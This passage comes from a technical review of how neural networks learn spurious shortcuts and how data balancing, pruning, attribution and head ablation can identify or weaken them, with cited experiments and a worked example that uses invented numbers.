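At r = 0.9, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.1, or 9:1. Chou and Hoang get the same figure by counting examples and treat it as a minimum. At the end of training, they measured average ratios of 8.8 in the one-layer, one-head network and 16.8 in the two-layer, two-head network. With balanced data, both ratios were close to 1.

A 9:1 ratio is not enough by itself to move a network off the shortcut. Each minority example pushes nine times as hard on the shortcut's weight, but the majority has nine times as many examples, so the total pushes cancel (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9) and a one-layer network can keep using the shortcut. The two-layer networks had a higher ratio, but it was measured at the end of training, when most of them had already generalized, so it could be either a cause or a result of the reorganization.

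### The head that changes its role

Chou and Hoang followed individual attention heads through training. At r = 0.9, heads first learned to attend to larger numbers, which is how a network finds the largest one. In the two-layer, two-head networks, the correlation between attention and a number's size peaked at 0.98 and later fell to 0.68. By the end, the largest number received 22% of the attention in networks that had generalized and 62% in those that had not.

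The heads' output also separated odd numbers from even ones more clearly. A score for this separation rose from 0.80, when the preference for large numbers was strongest, to 0.864 at generalization, out of a possible 0.867. A head that reads all five numbers and marks which are odd gives later layers the information they need to work out whether the sum is odd.

A second head seems to speed up the change. One head learns the shortcut early, and the first head that supports both kinds of example appears at around epoch 960, compared with epoch 3,226 in two-layer networks with one head per layer. Chou and Hoang identified such heads by removing them and by swapping their activations between examples. They call their evidence correlational and leave interventions that would test what caused the change to future work.

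The same measurements suggest another explanation, that the shortcut may have helped by building a component the generalizing solution also needs. Both solutions require determining whether a single number is odd or even, and balanced data may have done little to encourage this. The two-layer, two-head network trained on balanced data never learned it well, with an odd-even score of only 0.29. Balancing did keep the network from relying on the largest number, which received only 8% of its attention, but the network still failed to learn the correct rule.

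Higher weight decay made success less stable. At r = 0.9, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head networks still reached 100%, but 15 of them later returned to the shortcut.

The harm from balancing also depends on the task. When Chou and Hoang used numbers from 0 to 10, all ten two-layer, two-head networks generalized even with balanced data. When the label was the sum's remainder after division by 3 and the shortcut used the first number, the networks generalized in 0% of seeds at r = 0.33, the accuracy of guessing, but in 93% at r = 0.15 and 90% at r = 0.50. A shortcut less reliable than guessing therefore helped about as much as a more reliable one. With the largest number as the shortcut, the best two-layer network generalized in 27% of seeds and a one-layer network in 50%, so extra depth doesn't always help.

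### When both rules fit every example

Training data can also favour one rule when the two never disagree. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, proved this for a small copying task. Each sequence contains a special trigger token twice, and the model has to repeat whatever followed the first trigger. With three irrelevant tokens before each trigger, a training sequence looks like this:

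x x x **t o** x x x **t** ?

The second trigger is in position 9 and the answer, *o*, is in position 5. An induction head looks for the token after the earlier *t*. A positional shortcut looks at position 5 whenever the second trigger is in position 9. The number of irrelevant tokens, ℓ, varies between training sequences, but within each sequence it is the same before the first trigger as between the answer and the second trigger. The answer is therefore always at the halfway point, and both rules give the right answer. In a test sequence with one irrelevant token before the first trigger and five before the second, the answer moves to position 3, but the shortcut still looks at position 5.

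Kawata and colleagues analysed a one-layer transformer after a single large training step on each of its two weight matrices. They gave each token's vector the identity of the previous token, which a real transformer would need an earlier layer to supply. The attention score for each token is then roughly a sum of two terms, one for its position and one for whether it follows the trigger. If a share q_ℓ of the training sequences has length ℓ, and there are N possible triggers, the strengths of the terms are roughly proportional to

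positional link for length ℓ: q_ℓ / ℓ

induction head: (1/N) · Σ_ℓ q_ℓ / ℓ

The division by ℓ arises because an untrained model spreads its attention evenly, so each token in a long sequence has a smaller effect. Each length needs its own positional link, such as the one from position 9 to position 5, but all lengths strengthen the same induction head. Varied training data therefore divide the shortcut into many weak links without dividing the induction head.

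The max-sum ratio compares the strongest positional link with the total:

R = max_ℓ (q_ℓ / ℓ) / Σ_ℓ (q_ℓ / ℓ)

For sequences that all have ℓ = 3, R is 1. If the lengths 3 to 8 are equally common, the common factor q_ℓ cancels and

R = (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8) = 0.333 / 1.218 = 0.27

Training on six longer lengths, 10 to 15, gives a ratio of 0.20, so longer sequences help even when the number of different lengths stays the same.

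The model learns to generalize when R is below a threshold proportional to 1/N, and fails on some test sequences when R is above another threshold of the same order. More triggers make generalization harder because each one gets a smaller share of the induction signal.

Kawata and colleagues also derived the mix of lengths that uses the least compute while keeping R at or below 1/N, taking the compute for a sequence to be ℓ². It contains only lengths 1 to N, each with a frequency proportional to its length. With four triggers, 10% of sequences have ℓ = 1, 20% have ℓ = 2, 30% have ℓ = 3 and 40% have ℓ = 4, and the average compute per sequence is 10. A mix with equal shares of every length from 1 upwards would have to extend to ℓ = 31 to bring R below 0.25, and its average would be 336.

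In experiments, accuracy on the altered sequences rose as the range of lengths grew. A three-layer transformer with MLP layers and ordinary training showed the same pattern, though the transition was less sudden. Singh and colleagues' matched drawings also preserved in-context learning without adding any example on which the two strategies give different outputs.

Language data can have similar effects. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) trained models to form questions and change verb tenses. Models learned rules about sentence structure from sentences with a clause embedded in the middle, and rules about word order from simpler sentences. When the training data had too little variety in sentence structure, models memorized individual patterns instead of learning either rule. Training on intermediate mixtures of the two sentence types was unstable, and outcomes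 differed across random seeds.

### How long the benefit lasts

A good choice of data early in training may not protect a network later. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, added textures to photographs of ten kinds of object. They varied how often the texture matched the object's class during early training, then fine-tuned the networks on data where texture was a strong cue. The table shows accuracy, in percent, on images whose texture belonged to the wrong class:

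| Texture matches the class in early training | Before fine-tuning | After 1 epoch | After 48 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 30.5 | 4.7 | 0 |
| 25% | 24.3 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 50% | 15.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 75% | 8.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One epoch of fine-tuning erased most of the benefit of the early training. The networks trained with random textures based 7% of their answers on the texture before that epoch and 83% after it. After 48 epochs, all the networks followed the texture completely.

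The benefit lasted longer in a simpler experiment with handwritten digits. After one epoch of fine-tuning, a small convolutional network correctly classified 63.3% of the conflicting images if textures had matched in 25% of its early training images, and 12.5% of them if textures had matched in 75%. Park and colleagues conclude that developers have to keep the cue unreliable throughout fine-tuning.

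Degrading the early training images did not help when texture remained a perfect cue. Park and colleagues tried this, and accuracy on conflicting photographs was 0% even before fine-tuning. Degradation can hide the object as well as the texture, so it doesn't necessarily make a model less likely to use the shortcut.

They also kept mostly pretrained networks fixed and trained only a simple classifier on their features. The classifier was right on 56.9% of conflicting photographs when textures were random in training, and on 11.4% when they matched perfectly. The features therefore contained much of the information needed to recognize the objects, as in Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer experiments, and the training data determined whether the classifier used it.

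Networks can keep relying on a shortcut after the examples that taught it are removed from the training data. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022), networks learned a shortcut from a few examples containing a particular pattern. After another 70 epochs without those examples, the same length as the original training, they relied on the pattern about as much as before. A method that estimates and subtracts the effect of deleted examples worked no better.

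The toy model suggests why. If an example lacks the pattern, s is 0, so the example doesn't push *a* up or down. Weakening the shortcut requires examples that contain the pattern but have a label that contradicts it.

### Removing the examples that teach the shortcut

Deleting the right examples before training can work well. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, found that a small share of the examples containing a cue can account for most of the shortcut. They drew a line through the centre of 100 images from one class of an object-recognition dataset, only 0.2% of the training set. They chose the images by difficulty, using how far an early network's predicted probabilities *p* were from the correct label *y*:

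difficulty = ‖p − y‖

When the line was on the 100 hardest images of one class, the trained network assigned that class to nearly every test image that had the same line but came from a second class. When the line was on the 100 easiest images, the network made almost none of these errors. It relied on the line in the first half of training and then stopped.

The factor e in the toy model explains this. Once a network recognizes an easy object, e is close to zero and the example no longer strengthens the shortcut. If the object is hard to recognize, e stays large until the network uses the line.

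Mulchandani and Kim then trained a network to classify celebrity photographs as male or female. In the training set, 10% of the men wore glasses and none of the women did, so glasses became a shortcut for "male". Removing a small number of the hardest photographs of men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses, but removing up to 97% of the easiest ones did not help.

This shortcut was weak enough that photographs with glasses were about equally common at every level of difficulty. A developer could therefore remove the hardest photographs in each class without knowing that glasses were the problem. The method also reduced errors on a set of naturally occurring shortcuts, such as using snow to identify skis.

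Removing the hardest examples would be harmful when the shortcut is strong. When most water birds are over water, the background makes even poorly visible birds easy to classify. The hardest photographs are then mostly birds on mismatched backgrounds, and these are the examples the network needs. Mulchandani and Kim therefore used group labels in this case and removed the hardest examples only from groups where the cue matched the label. For MNLI, the cue was negation words, not word overlap.

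| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training (%) | Worst group, after pruning (%) | Average, ordinary training (%) | Average, after pruning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.8 | 90.9 | 98.1 | 92.5 |
| MNLI | 65.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 81.1 |

Mulchandani and Kim describe these results as state of the art, but their own comparison includes group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with high loss and reached 77.7% on the worst group in MNLI. Last-layer retraining reached 90.2% on Waterbirds with a higher average accuracy of 97.0%. Pruning is therefore one of several methods that work against a strong shortcut once a developer has group labels.

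*Better than Balancing* looks for harmful examples more directly. It uses data attribution, which estimates how each training example affects a model's behaviour, to find those that contribute most to the shortcut. Removing them reduced the final classifier's bias. However, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) found in *DROP* that existing methods for pruning datasets to reduce their size can produce highly biased classifiers.

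### Tracing an attention head to its training data

Data attribution can also measure a training example's effect on a particular component. Researchers have used this and related methods to study how components form and to improve scores on reasoning or science questions. None of the experiments below targets a known shortcut.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced induction heads to their training examples in four Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. They estimated the influence of an example *z* on a head as

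influence(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

Here L(z) is the model's loss on the example, f measures how well the head performs its function, and H describes the curvature of the loss. Both gradients are taken only with respect to the head's weights. The formula estimates how much f would change if the example counted slightly more in training.

The most influential examples were highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX and meaningless strings that repeat the same few letters. Chen and colleagues then retrained the models after removing or duplicating up to 10% of the examples. Removing the most influential ones made the induction heads form later, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating the same number of randomly chosen examples had little effect.

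By the end, however, the heads were about equally strong in all these models. They also continued to develop when Chen and colleagues ignored a random 95% of the examples during part of training. Copying is useful on so much ordinary text that removing the strongest examples only slows the heads' development. By contrast, Şahin and colleagues largely prevented copying by removing the training reward for it.

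Examples selected for one induction head also affected the others, so a developer could use this method to encourage or delay a function but not to choose which head performs it. Controlling the function is enough if the aim is to change the rule the network learns. If two strategies compete, delaying one might change which wins, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

They also used a language model to turn the influential patterns into programs that generate similar text. Adding this text strengthened induction heads by 10% to 16% by the end of the training period studied. Patterns found with the smallest model worked in all four models, and they worked better in the largest model than patterns found with the largest model itself.

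### Generating data by steering circuits

In *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation*, Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) used circuits to write new training questions. They scored existing science questions on how consistently a model learns them, how difficult they are early in training, and how closely their gradients match those of validation questions. For each score, they found the connections in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct that distinguished high-scoring from low-scoring questions. Removing 250 of these connections, about 0.3% of the total, almost eliminated the correlation between the model's original scores and its new ones.

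They then steered the circuits while the model wrote questions. As with persona vectors, they took the difference between the average activations on high-scoring and low-scoring questions and added a multiple of it in selected parts of the network. They also adjusted attention in selected heads. This produced separate sets of learnable, challenging and well-aligned questions. They trained a smaller model on a mixture of original and generated questions, starting with mostly learnable ones and moving towards challenging ones.

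On SciQ, the science test they used to find the circuits, this raised accuracy from 83.4% to as much as 85.8%. Questions generated with ordinary prompts gave at most 83.7%. The order made little difference. In a later comparison, the intended order gave 85.2% and the reverse order gave 84.8%.

The method did not improve accuracy on a second science test, ARC-Easy. The model scored 76.2% after training on the original questions alone and 74.1% to 74.9% with the steered ones. Lee and colleagues treat ARC-Easy as an out-of-distribution test, but its questions are not ones where a known shortcut gives the wrong answer, so a better score would not show that the model had stopped using a shortcut.

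Their measure of difficulty is also the one Mulchandani and Kim used for pruning. Adding hard questions may therefore be risky if they contain a misleading cue, since models learn a shortcut most strongly from hard examples.

### Scoring examples by weakening heads

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, selected examples that depend on retrieval heads. These are attention heads that attend most strongly to a word in the prompt when the model copies it. The method has three steps:

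1. Rank the heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by how much of the relevant text they help to copy.
2. Make a weakened copy of the model in which the top 5% of heads attend equally to every token.
3. Score each worked solution by how much its loss rises in the weakened model:

score = (loss in weakened model − loss in original model) / loss in original model

If the loss rises from 100 to 130, the score is 0.3. Liu and colleagues selected 1,000 of 59,000 problems in this way and fine-tuned the larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on solutions written by one of two other models. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on four tests of mathematics and science:

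| How the 1,000 problems were chosen | Solutions by Gemini | Solutions by DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 47.9 | 60.0 |
| With help from people | 56.5 | 65.4 |
| By *AIR* | 54.8 | 67.1 |

They also scored individual steps in the solutions. Doubling the weight of the top 20% of steps in the human-selected set raised the average from 65.4% to 70.3%, while doing the same for randomly chosen steps made almost no difference. The largest gain, from 56.7% to 66.7% on a mathematics competition, was three more correct answers out of 30. *AttentionInfluence* (2025) applies a similar method to pretraining data and also reports better performance on later tests.

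These results show that weakening heads can identify training data that is useful for reasoning. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the fine-tuned models relied less on any shortcut.

A developer could calculate the same score with shortcut heads instead of retrieval heads, but would have to know whether useful examples have positive or negative scores. In the first toy model of sentence entailment, removing the shortcut lowers the loss on pairs where the two rules disagree, so the most useful examples have negative scores. In the second, the generalizing solution also needs the word-matching heads. Switching them off raises the loss on swapped pairs but doesn't change it on ordinary pairs, so the useful examples have positive scores.

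## How can one tell in advance whether an edit will spare the generalizing solution?

Before removing, freezing or retraining the components behind a shortcut, a developer needs to know whether the generalizing solution uses them too. Ordinary test accuracy isn't enough to tell, since it barely changed when Bhaskar and colleagues removed the attention heads that BERT needed to compare roles. Several other measurements can also mislead, including some that researchers designed to identify which components matter.

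### Where a behaviour sits and where to edit it

It seems natural to edit a behaviour in the place where localization finds it, and early methods for changing facts in language models did so. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether this helps. They located 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, by causal tracing:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and store the output of every layer. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
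2. Add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Keep the noise, but restore the stored outputs of a few neighbouring MLP layers and measure how much of the probability returns.

If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.47, their tracing effect would be (0.47 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.51. Hase and colleagues then used ROME, an editing method, to change one MLP layer so that the model would give a false answer, and repeated this at different layers.

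The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked. Adding the tracing effect for each fact raised this only to 94.8%. This may be partly because ROME's average scores were above 96% at every layer except the last, leaving little for tracing to explain. But tracing also added little for other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact, explaining at most another 3.2% of the variation. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers supply.

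An edit can override a fact without removing it from the model. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the layers that look up a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, from the components that later pass it to the output. Methods that trace the output favour the later components. According to the paper, edits there may be less robust if someone extracts the fact in another way. Editing the later components of a shortcut could similarly leave its cue available to other parts of the network.

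Researchers also can't validate one localization method by comparing it with another. *LACUNA* points out that this comparison measures only whether the two methods agree, so the paper fixes the location of the knowledge before training.

How much the representations of two abilities overlap may matter as much as where they are in the model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) used the same data and the same three unlearning algorithms throughout and varied only the model. With all three algorithms, models that represented the unwanted and wanted knowledge more separately gave a better balance between forgetting the first and keeping the second.

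### Self-repair

Ablation is a more direct test, but it can make an important component look unimportant because later components can compensate for its removal (self-repair).

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer with that layer's output on a different prompt. In some cases, a later attention layer then contributed more to the original answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

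To measure self-repair, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compare two quantities. A head's direct effect is the amount it adds to the right answer's score without going through any later component. The total effect of an ablation is the change in that score once later components have responded:

self-repair = change in the final score − change in the head's direct effect

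If a head directly adds 0.5 to the final score and ablating it lowers that score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Ablation alone would understate the head's direct contribution by more than half.

Some self-repair comes from the ablation method. The model divides its final residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the other components' contributions grow. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough guide, that this offsets 30% of a head's direct effect. Setting a head's output to zero distorts the size most, so they recommend either holding the divisor fixed or using a different ablation method. Self-repair also varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original effect, so a single correction factor won't work.

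A backup component can look useless until the component it replaces is removed. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 predicts "Mary" with the help of three main attention heads and eight backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three main heads reduces Mary's lead over John, initially 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing the main heads and backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. On some sentence types, removing BERT's word-matching heads together also did more damage than removing them separately.

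Gong and colleagues look for backups by scoring each head *u* after removing a chosen set S:

score(u) = effect of removing u when S is already gone − effect of removing u when S is present

This score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the figure to about 40%, so the score depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is disrupted.

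Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most such components don't switch on after an ablation. They were already opposing the removed signal. Using prompts about whether a statement is true, Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength λ of an important signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed). The contribution of a later component was close to a straight line:

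contribution = own + γλ

If *own* is 0.5 and γ is −1, the component contributes −0.5 in the normal model and +0.5 when the signal is absent, so its role seems to reverse even though its rule is the same. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Standard ablations set λ to a different, uncontrolled value on each prompt, which might explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found. Testing an edit at several strengths would show whether its effect changes steadily.

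This kind of opposition also occurs without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers partly undo each other's output in five of seven model families. A feature in one layer's output may therefore be mostly gone a layer later, so editing it in the first layer's output might have little effect.

### Attention patterns and heads that are active together

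Looking at attention costs less than ablating every head, but it may not identify the heads that matter. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, grouped heads that tended to focus their attention on the same inputs, then checked each group with what he calls a closure test:

1. Measure the loss, the accuracy and the right token's score on 2,000 examples.
2. Set the outputs of all the heads in the group to zero and measure again.
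3. Do the same with five random sets of equally many heads.
4. Accept the group only if removing it makes predictions worse, and by more than removing the random sets does.

The table shows the change in loss, where a positive number means worse predictions:

| Model and text | Heads in the group | Group removed | Random sets removed (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, artificial repeated patterns | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 |
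| Pythia 1B, artificial repeated patterns | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 |
| OLMo 1B, natural text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 |
| Pythia 1B, natural text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 |
| OLMoE, natural text like that used to find the group | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 |
| OLMoE, other natural text | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 |

The groups in OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B passed, although the 25-head group passed only weakly. For Pythia on natural text, the loss hardly changed, but accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1% and the right token's score fell by 3, so the loss alone would have been misleading. In OLMoE, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks, the heads were active together more consistently than chance would explain, yet removing them improved predictions.

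Xu also tested heads at different stages of training. Early in Pythia's training, heads that attended strongly to the previous token had no measurable effect. In OLMo, heads that later attended to the first token mattered for accuracy before they developed that pattern.

Five random sets give only a rough estimate of normal variation. One group's effect on loss was 36 standard deviations from the random average, largely because those five sets happened to give very similar results. A closure test on ordinary text can also show that a group matters, but not whether it supports the shortcut, the generalizing solution or both.

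### Simplified models that match only on familiar data

Researchers often study a simplified copy of a network because it is easier to understand. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether such copies generalize like the original. They trained small transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep, then simplified the vectors that determine where the second layer attends.

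Reducing these vectors to four dimensions left nearly all predictions unchanged on arrangements of brackets that had occurred in training. On new arrangements, the original model remained almost perfect, but the simplified copy often gave different answers. In contrast, a copy simplified so that each token attended to a single position did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training.

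A developer who tests an edit on a simplified copy could therefore overestimate or underestimate the damage. Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained on Java and tested on other programming languages, especially for predictions that require a precise rule. The pruned copies of BERT that matched the full model on MNLI but not on HANS had the same problem.

### Labelling heads by learning a gate for each

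Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, adjust all the heads together instead of ablating them one at a time. They freeze the model and multiply each head's output by a gate *g* between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts only the gates to minimize

loss = −Σ log P(right answer) − λ Σ_h σ⁻¹(g_h)

The function σ⁻¹ increases with the gate, so a positive λ encourages open gates and a negative λ encourages closed ones. Nam and colleagues first fit the gates with λ = 0, then continue once with a small positive λ and once with a small negative one. The two results give each head a label:

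| Label | Gate when training favours open gates | Gate when training favours closed gates |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High |
| Interfering | Low | Low |
| Irrelevant | High | Low |

In four Llama models, ablating heads in order of these scores had the expected effects, but the labels often changed between runs. Across all tasks, 84% of heads were labelled facilitating or interfering in at least one of ten runs, while on a grammar task at most 1.5% were labelled facilitating in every run. Several different sets of heads could evidently do the same task, so a head labelled "irrelevant" in one run may have had a substitute.

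For shortcuts, the choice of data matters even more. Suppose that removing a head lowers accuracy by 5 points on examples where the shortcut works and raises it by 30 points on examples where it fails. In a dataset with 95% of the first kind, the overall change is

0.95 × (−5) + 0.05 × 30 = −3.25 points

and the head seems to be facilitating. In an evenly mixed dataset, the change is +12.5 points and the same head seems to be interfering. Only separate measurements show that it helps in one case and harms in the other, which is what one would expect of a shortcut head.

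Nam and colleagues also fit gates that preserve performance on one dataset while destroying it on another. In one test, the gates were meant to stop a model from following instructions but let it keep learning from examples in the prompt. On a new task, giving the plural of a word, accuracy fell from 98% to 0% with instructions but only to 92% with examples. The reverse edit was less selective, reducing accuracy to 0% with examples but also to 21% with instructions.

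To use this method on a shortcut, a developer would have to use the gates to suppress the shortcut's wrong answers on examples where it disagrees with the generalizing solution. Making the model forget the ordinary training data could also suppress the generalizing solution, because it answers those examples correctly too.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an image classifier recognizes ten kinds of animal but relies too much on backgrounds. All the numbers below are invented. The classifier gets 92% of photographs right when the background is typical of the animal and 40% when it is typical of a different animal. A developer ablates four heads one at a time and records the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

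| Head removed | Typical background | Misleading background | Provisional label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | +18 | Shortcut only |
| 2 | −1 | −26 | Generalization only |
| 3 | −55 | −28 | Shared |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | Inert |

The developer also removes random heads from the same layers and finds that accuracy changes by no more than 2 points, so changes that small don't count. The choice of threshold affects how much sharing appears. *K-MSHC* (Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty, 2025) found that grammar and arithmetic tasks in Gemma-9B shared many weakly important heads but few of the most important ones.

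Removing head 2 barely affects results on photographs with typical backgrounds because the shortcut still gets them right. Removing a shared head can have just as little effect if other components keep the shortcut working without it, as happened with BERT's word-matching heads. Mistaking a shared head for one like head 2 does little harm, since a developer should leave both alone.

If there are ten classes, a classifier ruined by the edit would score about 10% on both typical and misleading backgrounds. With only two classes, it would score about 50%, so a classifier that scored 40% on misleading backgrounds before the edit would appear to have improved. Testing it on typical backgrounds as well would reveal the damage.

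Next, the developer removes the heads in pairs. If they act independently, the change should equal the sum of the separate changes. On misleading backgrounds:

| Heads removed | Sum of separate changes | Measured change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −8 | −27 | −19 |
| 1 and 3 | −10 | −28 | −18 |
| 1 and 4 | +18 | +40 | +22 |
| 2 and 3 | −54 | −29 | +25 |
| 2 and 4 | −26 | −26 | 0 |
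| 3 and 4 | −28 | −28 | 0 |

Head 4 takes over part of the shortcut when head 1 is removed, and removing both raises accuracy on misleading backgrounds to 80%. Removing head 1 does not help if head 2 or head 3 is also missing, because the classifier then has no working generalizing solution to use instead.

The difference for heads 2 and 3 has another cause. Removing either head alone brings accuracy close to guessing, so removing both can't lower it by the sum of the two separate drops. Recording answer scores as well as accuracy would help separate such limits from real dependence between heads.

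Testing every pair soon requires too much computation, since BERT's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs. Gong and colleagues' method needs fewer tests because, after choosing head 1, a developer would remove it and then test each remaining head once.

Removing heads 1 and 4 is the best candidate so far. Suppose this lowers accuracy on typical backgrounds from 92% to 83%. This loss is real but expected, because the shortcut had produced some of the correct answers. The developer then tests the edit on new photographs where the shortcut fails for a different reason. If the earlier misleading backgrounds were pasted in, the new set might contain real photographs of animals in unusual places.

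If accuracy on these rises from 55% to 71%, the edit has probably weakened the background rule in general. If it stays at 55%, the heads may have responded only to something about the pasted images. This test matters because edits can transfer poorly, as the CLIP edit did when applied beyond Waterbirds to other animals in unusual surroundings.

### When nobody knows the shortcut

The procedure needs examples where the shortcut fails, and a developer who doesn't know what the shortcut is may have none. Some measurements don't need such examples. Gong and colleagues' score uses only changes in the model's output, so it doesn't require correct answers. Ahmad and colleagues estimated from the weights alone how strongly two components interact, and their estimates had rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 with the measured effects. But neither method shows whether a component supports the generalizing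 solution or the shortcut, and the estimate from the weights also doesn't show whether one component opposes or reinforces the other.

Other methods use an assumption in place of the missing examples. For their masks, Meissner and colleagues assume that a weak model gets its right answers from the shortcut. For pruning without group labels, Mulchandani and Kim assume that the shortcut itself is weak.

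A developer can also look for the shortcut first and then build the examples. For example, after using Eshuijs and colleagues' token scores to find a rating such as "4/10" in a film review, the developer can easily change the rating and leave the rest of the review alone. Finding less visible cues might require inspecting features, as Marks and colleagues did.

Friedman and colleagues' tests suggest that a developer could also vary something the right rule should handle, such as the depth of the brackets, without naming a shortcut. Their original models got only about 75% of the deeper brackets right. Failures like these could replace examples with a known misleading cue, though some may have causes other than a shortcut.
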